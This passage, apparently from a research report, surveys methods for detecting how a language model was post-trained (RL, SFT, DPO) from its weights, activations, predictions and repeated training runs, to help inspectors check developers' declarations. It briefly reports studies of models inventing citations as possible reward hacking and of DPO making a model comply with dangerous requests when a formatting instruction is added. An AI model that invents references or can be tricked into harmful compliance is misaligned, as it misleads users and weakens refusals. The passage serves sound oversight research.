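Released models suggest that longer RL runs change more weights. Zhu and colleagues list five RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two from NVIDIA's ProRL project, which ran RL for an unusually long time, have 38% and 36% of their weights unchanged, while the other three have between 46% and 54%. The ProRL models were also trained on more varied tasks, so run length may not be the only cause.

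A sparsity cut-off set on short RL runs could therefore miss the longest ones, which regulators probably care about most. It could also mistake a brief SFT run for RL because the run hadn't had time to change many weights. Leverage stayed steady across OLMo 2 1B's RLVR checkpoints, so it seems more promising than sparsity for long runs, although one released RL stage is weak evidence.

### Whether any difference remains at matched settings

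Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain why RL's weight changes are sparse. The training software they examined keeps 32-bit master weights, so small steps that kept moving a weight in the same direction would eventually add up to a visible change. They conclude that RL concentrates its visible changes in particular regions of the model, and that bfloat16 makes the rest look unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, as expected under both explanations.

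Their evidence for preferred regions comes from the five RL models descended from the DeepSeek checkpoint. For each pair of models, they calculated what share of the weights changed in either model had changed in both. In one middle layer, the share was between 55% and 60%, whereas it would have been 37% to 47% if the changes had been randomly distributed. The changed weights also formed stripes along rows and columns, and in a training run of their own, the pattern persisted from step 240 to step 1,200.

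The overlap in changed weights shows that RL runs from one checkpoint have something in common, but SFT at the same learning rate might share it. Rounding erases small updates less often when the weight itself is small, and all five models started with the same small weights, so any method that takes small steps would produce some overlap. The random baseline doesn't account for this. A fairer baseline would shuffle the changes only among weights of similar size.

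Shiromani's runs give stronger reasons to think that a difference remains. At a displacement of 0.001, DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B had two to four times the leverage of SFT, with the same starting checkpoint, source dataset and training precision. A second difference is that GRPO's leverage did not decline, which may be more useful because it describes a whole run rather than one point. But the GRPO runs used mathematics problems, while the SFT and DPO runs used general chat data, so the training text could explain this second difference.

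No one has yet run SFT and RLVR from the same checkpoint, on the same questions, with the same learning rate, batch size and precision. The SFT run could use correct answers that the model wrote before training. If leverage still fell during SFT and stayed level during RLVR, the training method would be a much more likely cause than the settings. For now, a difference between the methods at matched settings is plausible, but it is probably far smaller than the released checkpoints suggest.

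### Controls for a forensic test

An inspector who wants to attribute a weight pattern to RL needs at least four controls:

- Matched learning rate. The comparison models should include SFT runs at rates typical of RL, such as 10⁻⁶, with similar batch sizes and numbers of steps. If the developer hasn't disclosed the rate, the inspector can run SFT at several and treat the result as evidence of RL only if it lies outside the range of all of them.
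- Matched displacement. The inspector should save checkpoints throughout each SFT run and compare the target with the one that has moved equally far.
- Known storage format. Both checkpoints should be in the same format before anyone counts unchanged weights. If the starting checkpoint is in 32-bit format and the later one in bfloat16, rounding alone will make nearly every weight look changed.
- Known training precision. The inspector needs to know whether the developer kept 32-bit master weights, and the comparison runs should do the same.

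Displacement is the easiest variable to match because the inspector can measure it directly. Tülu 3 8B's RLVR stage had a leverage of 621 at a displacement of 0.00071. Shiromani's low-rate SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B had a leverage of 804 at 0.0005 and 235 at 0.001. If leverage follows a power law between those points, it would be about 430 at 0.00071. The RLVR stage's leverage is then about 1.4 times the SFT estimate, a gap that the different base models could easily produce. An inspector would need to repeat the SFT run from Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint before drawing any conclusion from the gap.

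Training precision is harder to check from outside, but the weights may indicate it. Without master weights, changes should become very rare in weights larger than roughly 256 to 512 times the learning rate. With master weights, small steps add up, so some larger weights should change too. Plotting the share of changed weights against their starting size might therefore reveal the precision and give a rough estimate of the learning rate. Researchers could test this on runs where they know both.

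## What activations and outputs show at each released stage

An inspector without an earlier checkpoint to subtract has to rely on a model's activations and outputs. Researchers can use the released families to learn how much these reveal, by running the same prompts through every stage and seeing where the results change.

### Attributing a change to a stage

Suppose a base model shows some habit in 10% of its answers, the SFT checkpoint in 50%, and the DPO and RLVR checkpoints in 55%. Researchers would attribute 40 percentage points of the increase to SFT, 5 to DPO and none to RLVR. These differences show what each stage added in this order, but not what the same method would add in a different order. SFT usually comes first and moves the weights about a hundred times as far as the later stages do, so it has the best chance of producing any change that post-training can.

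Each stage also has its own data. A measurement is evidence of the method if it changes when a developer trains on the same questions with RL instead of SFT, and stays about the same when the questions change. If it mainly changes with the questions and answers, it is evidence of the data. An inspector checking a developer's declaration that it used no RL needs evidence of the method.

### Invented references

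*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* followed Tülu 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 13B through all their stages, with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure ones, and a third had no real reference as an answer. Every question came in four versions: plain, with a request for at least two citations, with permission to admit uncertainty, and with a request for a long answer that didn't mention sources.

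The table gives the share of answers that cited anything, real or invented, across all four versions.

| Family | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the increase came with SFT, and RLVR added at most half a point. Invented references followed the same pattern. The odds that an answer contained one were 10 times the base model's after SFT and 17 times after DPO, and they stayed at 17 times after RLVR. In these families, you can't tell from the habit whether a model went through RLVR, because the DPO checkpoint behaves the same way.

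Invented references are more useful for detecting post-training in general. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained checkpoints and fell from 9% to 1% in the base models. An inspector could run this comparison on a single checkpoint by changing the prompt. Longer answers don't explain the rise, because asking for a long answer produced invented references only 45% of the time. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the registered procedure for checking references wrongly accepted some invented ones as real. Without the later correction, the rise is from 32% to 57%.

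The test would also have wrongly flagged the Qwen2.5-72B base model, which went from 48% to 72%, much like a post-trained model. The cause is unknown. Alibaba may have included instruction data in its base training, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, but it hasn't published that data.

The results also don't show that training rewarded invented references. Contrary to the study's prediction, these did not increase most for obscure works, where a model is likely to guess. Post-trained models may invent references simply because they follow the instruction to cite something. Testing the reward explanation would require training models with different rewards.

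### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock asked checkpoints of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. He reports the results as d′, which converts to a more familiar number:

$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and A is the chance that the model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value means the model tends to rate the human text as more AI-like. Laubrock also ran a similar test on true and false statements containing "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The table gives A for five of these comparisons.

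| Model and task | Base | After SFT | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B, textbook summaries | 62% | 49% | 50% after RL, 49% after DPO, 49% at the end |
| OLMo 2 7B, textbook summaries | 47% | 36% | 37% after DPO, 38% after RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, chat messages | 49% | 47% | 42% after DPO |
| OLMo 2 7B, negated statements | 71% | 99% | 99% at the end |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, negated statements | 27% | 100% | 100% at the end |

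Most changes again appeared at SFT. The main exception was Olmo 3 Instruct on chat messages, where the decline came with DPO. Apertus showed no clear change at any stage on newspaper articles. Its RL stage added almost nothing, even though it came directly after SFT, without DPO in between.

SFT made the models worse at one task and better at the other, so we can't predict the direction of the change from the use of SFT alone, but we may be able to from the SFT data. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT mixture and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

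His fine-tuning runs from the OLMo 2 7B base, which differed only in a small set of added examples, test this more directly. When the added examples included about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles, A reached 94% on newspaper texts and 84% on textbook summaries, but only 34% on chat messages. With random labels on the same articles, A was 48%, 51% and 44%. The training method was identical, so these differences are evidence about the training data. The model trained on correct labels had learned what distinguishes AI-written news from human news, but those cues suggested the wrong answer in chat messages. An inspector who tested only chats might wrongly conclude that the developer had taught the model false labels.

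The experiment doesn't explain why Ai2's own SFT made authorship judgments worse. A run with 20,000 of the original conversations and no added judgments didn't reproduce the decline.

A different measurement from the same study looks more promising as a general test for post-training. Laubrock told each model that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For a reader who takes this at face value, the log-odds of answering "AI" should differ between the two prompts by

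$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\ln 16\approx 2.77$$

The six base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six final models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. A cut-off of 2.5 would therefore classify eleven of the twelve correctly. It would misclassify Olmo 3 7B Think, which shifted by 1.21 despite having been through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The shift also depends on the prompt's wording, and in Gemma 3 4B's final model it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt named the human share first. Anyone using such a cut-off would have to keep the prompt the same and test the cut-off on new models, since 2.5 was chosen from the same twelve results it classifies.

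### Activations after reinforcement learning alone

RL may leave a model's activations almost unchanged. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) studied whether classifiers that recognise harmful requests from a base model's activations still work after further training. A preliminary run included four SimpleRL-Zoo models, which went straight from the base model to RL. On safe and unsafe requests, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, an angle of at most about one degree. For models distilled from DeepSeek R1, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96, or roughly 16 to 38 degrees.

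This gap could reflect how much training each model had rather than a difference between RL and SFT. DeepSeek made the distilled models by SFT on 800,000 examples, whereas the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints all come from one RL project and had barely changed. Tsatsos left those checkpoints out of the main study for that reason, and warns against using them to draw conclusions about RL in general. The preliminary run was also less well documented, and Tsatsos did not record which of three possible releases served as the 7B mathematics model.

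Even if the gap held up, it would help only with models that had no SFT, because SFT before RL would already have moved the activations away from the base model's. The inspector also needs the base model for comparison, though only its activations.

How much activations appear to change in post-training also depends on where in the prompt an inspector records them. Laubrock compared base and post-trained checkpoints using a similarity score that equals 1 when the texts have the same arrangement in both. In the OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus models, the score was 0.97 to 0.999 at the words of the text being judged, but 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the model forms its answer. The score tends to be high with as few texts as he used, but the contrast suggests that averaging over a whole prompt could hide much of what post-training changed.

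### Which predictions reinforcement learning changes

A finer comparison looks at the probabilities for each next token. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had an RL-trained model write answers to competition mathematics problems, then computed what the base model would have predicted at every position in the same text. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

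$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

where p and q are the two models' probabilities and D_KL is the KL divergence. The result is 0 for identical predictions and at most ln 2, about 0.69. If one model gives two candidate tokens 60% and 40% and the other gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is only 0.02. With 90% and 10% reversed, it is 0.37.

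After RL training with SimpleRL, Qwen2.5-32B had a divergence near zero at more than 98% of positions. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes, the figure was more than 83%. SFT on the same base model changed predictions at many more positions and throughout the answer. The RL changes were concentrated near the beginning and, to a lesser extent, the end.

The few changed predictions accounted for the gain in accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved about 8% of problems and the SimpleRL model about 25%. In one test, the base model wrote the answers, but the SimpleRL model supplied the token wherever their predictions differed strongly. This replaced about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per answer, and raised accuracy to the SimpleRL model's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's answers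 lowered accuracy to 8%. RL mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. At the positions with large changes, the SimpleRL model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time.

Of the measurements in this section, the share of changed predictions is the best candidate for identifying the training method, because it separated SFT from RL on one base model. It is still far from a usable test. The two RL versions differ considerably from each other, and an SFT run with a very low learning rate would presumably also leave most predictions unchanged, as might rejection sampling.

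Olmo 3's five original RL-Zero models, each trained on different tasks, would allow a better check. If the share of changed predictions were similar in all five and much higher after Think SFT, the training questions would be less likely to explain the difference, though the learning rates would still differ.

An inspector could miss RL training by choosing the wrong prompts. Tsatsos also tested a SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B, and its activations on safe and harmful requests were almost identical to the base model's, even though SimpleRL training had tripled the base model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Similar activations on prompts unrelated to the training are therefore poor evidence that a developer used no RL.

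### Detecting problems used in reinforcement learning

An inspector may want to know whether a developer trained a model on particular problems, such as benchmark questions. For pretraining and SFT, the usual tests look for text to which the model gives an unusually high probability, because both methods directly raise the probability of the training text.

RLVR gives the model no solution to copy, so the inspector has no fixed answer text to check. Training is also not designed to make the question itself more probable. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead applied three likelihood tests to the model's own answers. The average AUC, the chance of ranking a random training problem above a random unused one, was between 0.42 and 0.53, about as good as guessing.

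Their alternative, Self-Critique, relies on RL narrowing the model's answers to problems it has practised. The model first gives its most likely answer. The inspector then shows it that answer and asks for a different solution. For each answer, the inspector records the entropy at every token,

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token v and high when it is undecided. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the length of the shorter answer divided by that of the longer. A high score means that the model followed much the same path even when asked to change it, which suggests that it had practised the problem.

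The average AUC across two AIME competitions and two sets of logic puzzles was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. On a smaller Qwen model, it was 0.60 to 0.61 for PPO, GRPO and DAPO. The test works with only the three most likely tokens at each step, so an inspector could run it through an API that returns a few probabilities.

These results are too weak to settle whether a developer used one particular problem. They are also imprecise because each AIME set has only 30 problems, half of them used in training. An AUC of 0.72 therefore has a 95% margin of error of nearly 0.2. Pooling many problems would help. If scores were normally distributed and independent, an AUC of 0.70 would put the average scores of 100 suspect and 100 unused problems about five standard errors apart. The unused problems would have to be equally difficult and similar in style, or the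 test might detect those differences instead.

Tao and colleagues mainly compare used and unused problems within models that they know went through RL. The score is therefore evidence about which problems were used, given that RL took place. To treat it as evidence of RL itself, researchers would need to show that SFT on the same problems doesn't raise it. Exposure to the problems before RL can also interfere with detection. On GSM8K, whose problems many models have probably seen in pretraining, Self-Critique worked better on the subset with weaker signs of that exposure.

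### Tracing what the data taught

Weight differences can also reveal the subject matter of post-training. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan took the strongest directions in the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, then looked for texts whose activations aligned with them. In OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, they found subjects that post-training had apparently emphasised, such as marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These subjects are evidence of what the training data contained, but the directions don't show whether the developer taught them through SFT, DPO or RL.

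Researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, traced a harmful behaviour to individual examples in OLMo 2's DPO data. After DPO, the model was more likely to comply with a dangerous request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The researchers ranked the preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched the activation change behind this behaviour. Retraining the model without the highest-ranked pairs, or with their preferred and rejected answers swapped, made the behaviour less common.

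This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between activations because the retraining changed only the data, not the method. The retraining was possible because Ai2 publishes both the SFT checkpoint and the preference pairs. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT on the preferred answers alone would have taught the model the same thing.

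## Run-to-run variation and how many reruns a verdict needs

Most released families have one checkpoint per stage, so they show the result of only one run of each recipe. A second run of the same recipe would give somewhat different weights, activations and answers. A difference in a measurement between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is therefore evidence about DPO only if it is larger than the difference would be between two SFT runs.

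Some of this variation comes from the random seed, a number that sets the order of the training data and any random starting values. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all of it, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started several pretraining runs of a one-billion-weight model with the same seed, code and data. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors differed between runs. When they repeated a full pretraining run with the same seed, the two finished models were 94% as far apart as models trained with different seeds.

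Researchers often ignore this variation when they compare recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and found that scores varied about twice as much as the usual sampling-only error bars would suggest.

Some measurements vary much less from run to run than others, so researchers have to estimate the variation separately for each one. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two DPO runs that differed only in seed. Each run left 63.3% of the weights unchanged, but the two runs changed partly different weights. Shiromani's two reruns of Ai2's DPO recipe also gave similar leverage.

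### Comparing a stage with its own reruns

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) made such an estimate for activations. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activations at one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as digits or web addresses, so researchers can compare two checkpoints feature by feature.

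Chen and colleagues ran each checkpoint on 500 passages of general text and recorded the activations at the last token. For Qwen3-1.7B, they did this in layers 14 and 22 and converted the activations into features with autoencoders trained only on the base model. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 50 are active at a time. For every feature i in the earlier layer and j in the later one, they computed how strongly the two were active together:

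$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_x a_i(x)\,b_j(x)$$

where a_i(x) and b_j(x) are the strengths of the two features on passage x. (They first dropped the smallest products in each passage.) The 10,000 pairs with the largest w are the edges of what they call the co-activation graph. An edge shows that two features tend to be active together, but not that one causes the other.

The displacement between two checkpoints with edge sets A and B is

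$$D=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 0 if the graphs are the same and 1 if they share no edges. If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 edges, D is about 0.058.

They then trained several models with each recipe and measured the displacement between each pair. Four runs give six distances, and the range of these is the rerun band. A run is outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

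All the Qwen runs trained the model in function calling, which means writing correctly formatted commands for other software. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The GRPO runs trained all the weights.

| Model and recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
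| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT is clearly outside its band on both models. (The fifth Qwen run is an earlier one that Chen and colleagues didn't use to build the band.) SFT that trained all the weights also passed the test, with distances of 0.308 to 0.319 from the base model, compared with 0.095 to 0.126 between reruns. SFT still stood out when Chen and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's trained features with random directions, so the result doesn't depend on the autoencoder having learned meaningful features. However, they measured this against the GRPO band.

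However, the SFT data consisted of only 900 examples of one task. Earlier research found that such narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in activations, and that mixing in pretraining text largely removes them. Chen and colleagues accept that their SFT result may be such a trace, so a broader SFT mixture might be harder to detect.

### Different hardware can look like training

DPO is at the edge of its band. Its average distance from the base model barely changes between 12 and 60 steps, while the number of runs outside the band goes from three to one and back to three. Such small differences can't support a verdict either way.

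Chen and colleagues withdrew a claim that the trace of DPO grew with training after they recomputed the graphs on one type of GPU and the pattern disappeared. The claim was based on counts of 0, 2 and 4 out of 4 in an earlier version of the study, for which they had computed the base model's graph on one type of GPU and most of the other graphs on another. When they rebuilt graphs from the same weights on a different type of GPU, the displacement was between 0.03 and 0.037, about as large as the distance between two training runs. An inspector should therefore measure both checkpoints on the same type of hardware, especially when the expected difference is small.

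The difference between SFT and DPO runs was clearer. After 29 steps, every SFT run was farther from the base model than every DPO run, and the gap between the two groups was about five times as wide as the spread within either. But the SFT runs used different data and a learning rate ten times higher, so the gap may not be due to the methods themselves.

### Why "inside the band" doesn't mean "unchanged"

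All five GRPO runs are inside their band, even though RL certainly changed the models. Accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling questions rose from 53% in the base model to about 89% in the GRPO model that Chen and colleagues tested.

Comparing distances can miss a change that is the same in every run. Suppose each run replaces the same 100 edges, plus another 100 at random that no other run replaces. Each run then differs from the base model by 200 edges, and any two runs also differ from each other by 200, even though half of each run's change is the same. Researchers could look for such a change by checking which edges all the runs replaced.

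The GRPO band is also wider than it should be, which makes it easier for a run to fall inside it. The runs lasted for different numbers of steps, and one used a different reward, so the distances between them reflect these differences as well as random variation.

The choice of text matters too. Chen and colleagues measured displacement on general text, where training on function calling might have little effect. On function-calling prompts, the reruns varied so much that the test no longer detected SFT either, so it couldn't show whether RL had an effect.

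To show that RL left no meaningful trace, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand the largest change they would treat as negligible and then show that the real change is smaller. Chen and colleagues didn't run one, and they describe the GRPO result as a non-detection. If an inspector gets the same result for a developer who denies using RL, that result doesn't confirm the denial.

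### A supposed sign of reinforcement learning in the base model

Without the base model for comparison, someone might conclude from the GRPO graph that RL makes a model rely on a few dominant features. The top 1% of active features in the graph's later layer receive 42.9% of the total edge weight. Randomly shuffling the weights in the base model's graph gives only about 33%, so the concentration is far too high to be chance.

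But the figure for the base model is 42.7%, and nearly all the dominant features are the same, so the concentration was there before RL began. The shuffling test shows that the pattern isn't random, but it can't show which stage of training produced it.

Chen and colleagues found two other measurements that mislead for reasons unrelated to post-training:

- The average number of active features is sometimes used as a sign that RL makes activations sparser. In the Qwen autoencoder it is always 50, because the autoencoder keeps exactly that many.
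- Concentration seemed to rise with model size, from 71% in the 1.7B model to 84% in an 8B model. These figures used the top 1% of all features in the dictionary, and the larger model's dictionary has twice as many. Among active features, the share fell from 42.7% to 35.2%.

An inspector who has only a final checkpoint should therefore run the same measurement on the most likely public base model before attributing anything to post-training.

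### How the number of reruns limits the evidence

The distance between the base model and the original SFT run is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. This figure describes the size of the effect, but it can't be converted directly into a probability because the standard deviation comes from only four runs, whose six pairwise distances aren't independent.

Chen and colleagues derive a limit on what one can prove from reruns alone. They start by assuming that the training stage changes the model no more than rerunning the recipe does, so the base model behaves like one more run. The k reruns and the base model are then k + 1 interchangeable models.

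A model is the odd one out if it is farther from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can qualify. If A and C both did, then for any third model G, A would be farther from G than C is, and C would be farther from G than A is, which is impossible.

Since the models are interchangeable, each has the same chance of being the odd one out. These k + 1 equal chances can add up to at most 1, so the chance p that it is the base model satisfies

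$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Four reruns therefore can't guarantee a p-value below 1/5, however far the base model is from them. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all of them outside the band. Chen and colleagues later extended their SFT band on Qwen to 20 runs, and all 20 were outside, which gives p = 1/21. Checking only one run's distance from the base model weakens the limit to 1/k.

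Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Suppose researchers run each recipe four times and rank the eight models by their distance from the base model. If the recipes made no difference, all 70 possible choices of the top four models would be equally likely, and only two of them separate the recipes completely. The chance of complete separation would therefore be 2/70, or about 0.03. With three runs of each recipe, it would be 2/20, or 0.1, so eight runs in total is the smallest number that gets below 0.05. The four SFT and four DPO runs separated completely at 29 steps, but Chen and colleagues calculated the probability after seeing that result, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence than a planned test.

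The first limit treats the base model as one more run, which is a little artificial because every run started from it. The assumption fits better when an inspector tests a developer's declaration that a checkpoint came from a certain recipe. Suppose the inspector reruns that recipe 19 times. If the declaration is true and the hardware makes no difference, the developer's checkpoint is one more run. An inspector who rejects the declaration only when the checkpoint is the odd one out would then wrongly reject at most 5% of true declarations. The limit doesn't cover how many false declarations the inspector would catch, which depends on how much the real recipe differed from the declared one.

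These limits apply only to the ranking of distances. The large gap for SFT and its repetition on Llama are further evidence, but neither has a guaranteed error rate.

### The Tülu 3 stages

Chen and colleagues also applied their measurement to the public Tülu 3 8B checkpoints. SFT displaced the base model's graph by 0.331, and DPO displaced the SFT model's graph by 0.204. RL displaced the DPO model's graph by 0.042 with PPO and by 0.094 with GRPO.

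The PPO and GRPO models are the closest thing this family has to a pair of reruns. The displacement between them is 0.097, though this isn't a true rerun distance because they were trained with different algorithms and settings. Both RL stages have smaller displacements than that, so the measurement doesn't distinguish the effect of RL from variation between RL runs. The SFT and DPO displacements are much larger, but 0.097 is the wrong comparison for them because SFT and DPO runs may vary by a different amount.

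Even if they were proper reruns, two runs couldn't give a p-value below 1/3, and more text or a better distance measure wouldn't lower that limit. Chen and colleagues looked for a second public DPO run from the same SFT checkpoint and found none. The only candidate was a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. Their own DPO band can't stand in for Tülu 3's either, because it comes from a smaller model trained on 398 preference pairs, while Tülu 3's DPO used about 271,000.

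The researchers planned to include OLMo 2 but couldn't find a public sparse autoencoder for its base model. Their test with random directions suggests that detecting SFT may not require one, although identifying which features changed would.

### How much behaviour varies between runs

Chang and colleagues measured the same kind of variation in behaviour. They started from DataDecide, a set of models that Ai2 trained on 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining runs per mixture at 1B. They post-trained each of these 75 base models with Tülu 3's SFT and OLMo 2 1B's DPO under two seeds that changed only the order of the data, which produced 150 models.

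Each model answered 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request, 20 times each. For every prompt, Chang and colleagues recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the limited number of answers.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data and pretraining seed, separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
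| Same data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different data | 0.779 |

The second figure comes from reruns of one base model on one of the data mixtures. Repeating pretraining considerably changed which prompts a model refused, but repeating post-training hardly did. The pattern of refusals was so specific to the pretraining run that it correctly matched all 75 pairs of models that shared a base model. So if two checkpoints with different base models refuse different prompts, that is weak evidence that their post-training differed.

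The overall rate at which models failed to refuse was less stable than the pattern across prompts. Of the variation between models in this rate, 49% came from the pretraining data, 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the post-training seed. A test based on the overall rate would therefore need more reruns than one based on the pattern.

Run-to-run variation also depends on the post-training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three base models on mixtures of political views, using five sequences of post-training stages and three seeds. The typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the base model and sequence. The spread was smaller for DPO than for SFT on all three base models, but adding GRPO after DPO had no consistent effect on it. A band measured for one stage or base model may therefore be much too narrow or too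 wide for another.

### Released sets of repeated runs

The largest public sets of repeated runs cover pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the existing Pythia run at each of five model sizes. It also lists two older sets: MultiBERTs, which repeats the training of the text-analysis model BERT, and a group of GPT-2 runs.

| Set | Repeated runs | Model size | Stages covered |
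|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 14M to 410M | Pretraining |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | BERT-base | Pretraining |
| GPT-2 runs | 10 across 2 sizes | 124M and 355M | Pretraining |
| DataDecide | 3 for each data mixture | 1B | Pretraining |
| Chang and colleagues | 2 or 4 for each base model | 150M, 300M and 1B | SFT followed by DPO |

PolyPythias shows why a handful of runs can mislead. At 410M, two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusual test scores. A researcher who picked four of the ten at random would miss both a third of the time, and would then underestimate how much the runs vary. For a given model size, accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

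Chang and colleagues' models are the most useful of these sets for forensics, because they repeat two post-training stages with recipes close to Ai2's. But four runs from one base model can't do better than 1/5 in the first test. Adding more runs takes fairly little compute at this size, since one 1B model took about 30 GPU-hours to post-train, compared with about 745 to pretrain.

None of these sets repeats an RL stage. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from one DeepSeek checkpoint, but the models differ in data and algorithm as well as seed, so the comparison can't isolate run-to-run variation.

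Repeating RL takes a lot of compute. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a study of how to trace models trained on another model's feedback, used 100 separate GRPO runs as its reference for each setting. In its Llama setting, each run made 16 attempts at each of 12,473 problems, or about 20 million attempts across the 100 runs. Apertus 1.5 8B's RL stage took about a million attempts, so the 19 reruns needed to reach the 0.05 significance level would take about 19 million for that stage alone.

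## Training and testing a classifier of post-training method

Leverage, update sparsity and changed predictions each provide partial evidence of how a developer trained a model. A classifier is a small program that combines such measurements. It learns from labelled examples which combinations go with which training method, then predicts the method used on a new model. Building one takes little work once the measurements exist, but testing it fairly is harder because the published checkpoints come from so few families.

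### Reading training history from weights

Researchers tried this on small networks before today's language models. Schürholt and Borth (2020) report in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* that, in 2020, Eilertsen and colleagues used a network's weights to predict its training settings, and Unterthiner and colleagues used them to predict its accuracy on new data. The field is now called weight-space learning, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to this work.

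One difficulty is that the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two equivalent models can have very different lists of weights. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, avoided this problem by turning each model into a graph, in which the order of the neurons doesn't matter. They trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia. Using only the weights, their best classifier told the two halves apart with 86% accuracy, while an ordinary neural network that read the raw weights reached only 50%.

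Those models had at most 5 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Olmo 3 7B, and all the fine-tuning used one method. An inspector who has the starting checkpoint can also avoid the reordering problem more easily, because training does not reorder the neurons, so the two checkpoints line up.

### Labels that the weights can support

A classifier should predict one part of the label described earlier, such as whether scores on the model's own answers shaped its training. The training and test sets should exclude models for which the answer is unknown.

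The researcher should also check that each labelled stage changed the model at all. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) left two public "DPO" comparisons out of its averages. In one, the matrices it studied had hardly changed, and in the other, the result matched the SFT comparison to four decimal places. A classifier trained on such pairs would learn from examples that show nothing about DPO.

Even correct labels may not match differences in the weights. The best evidence on this comes from LoRA, the cheaper kind of fine-tuning mentioned earlier. For each starting matrix W₀, it trains two narrow matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

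$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

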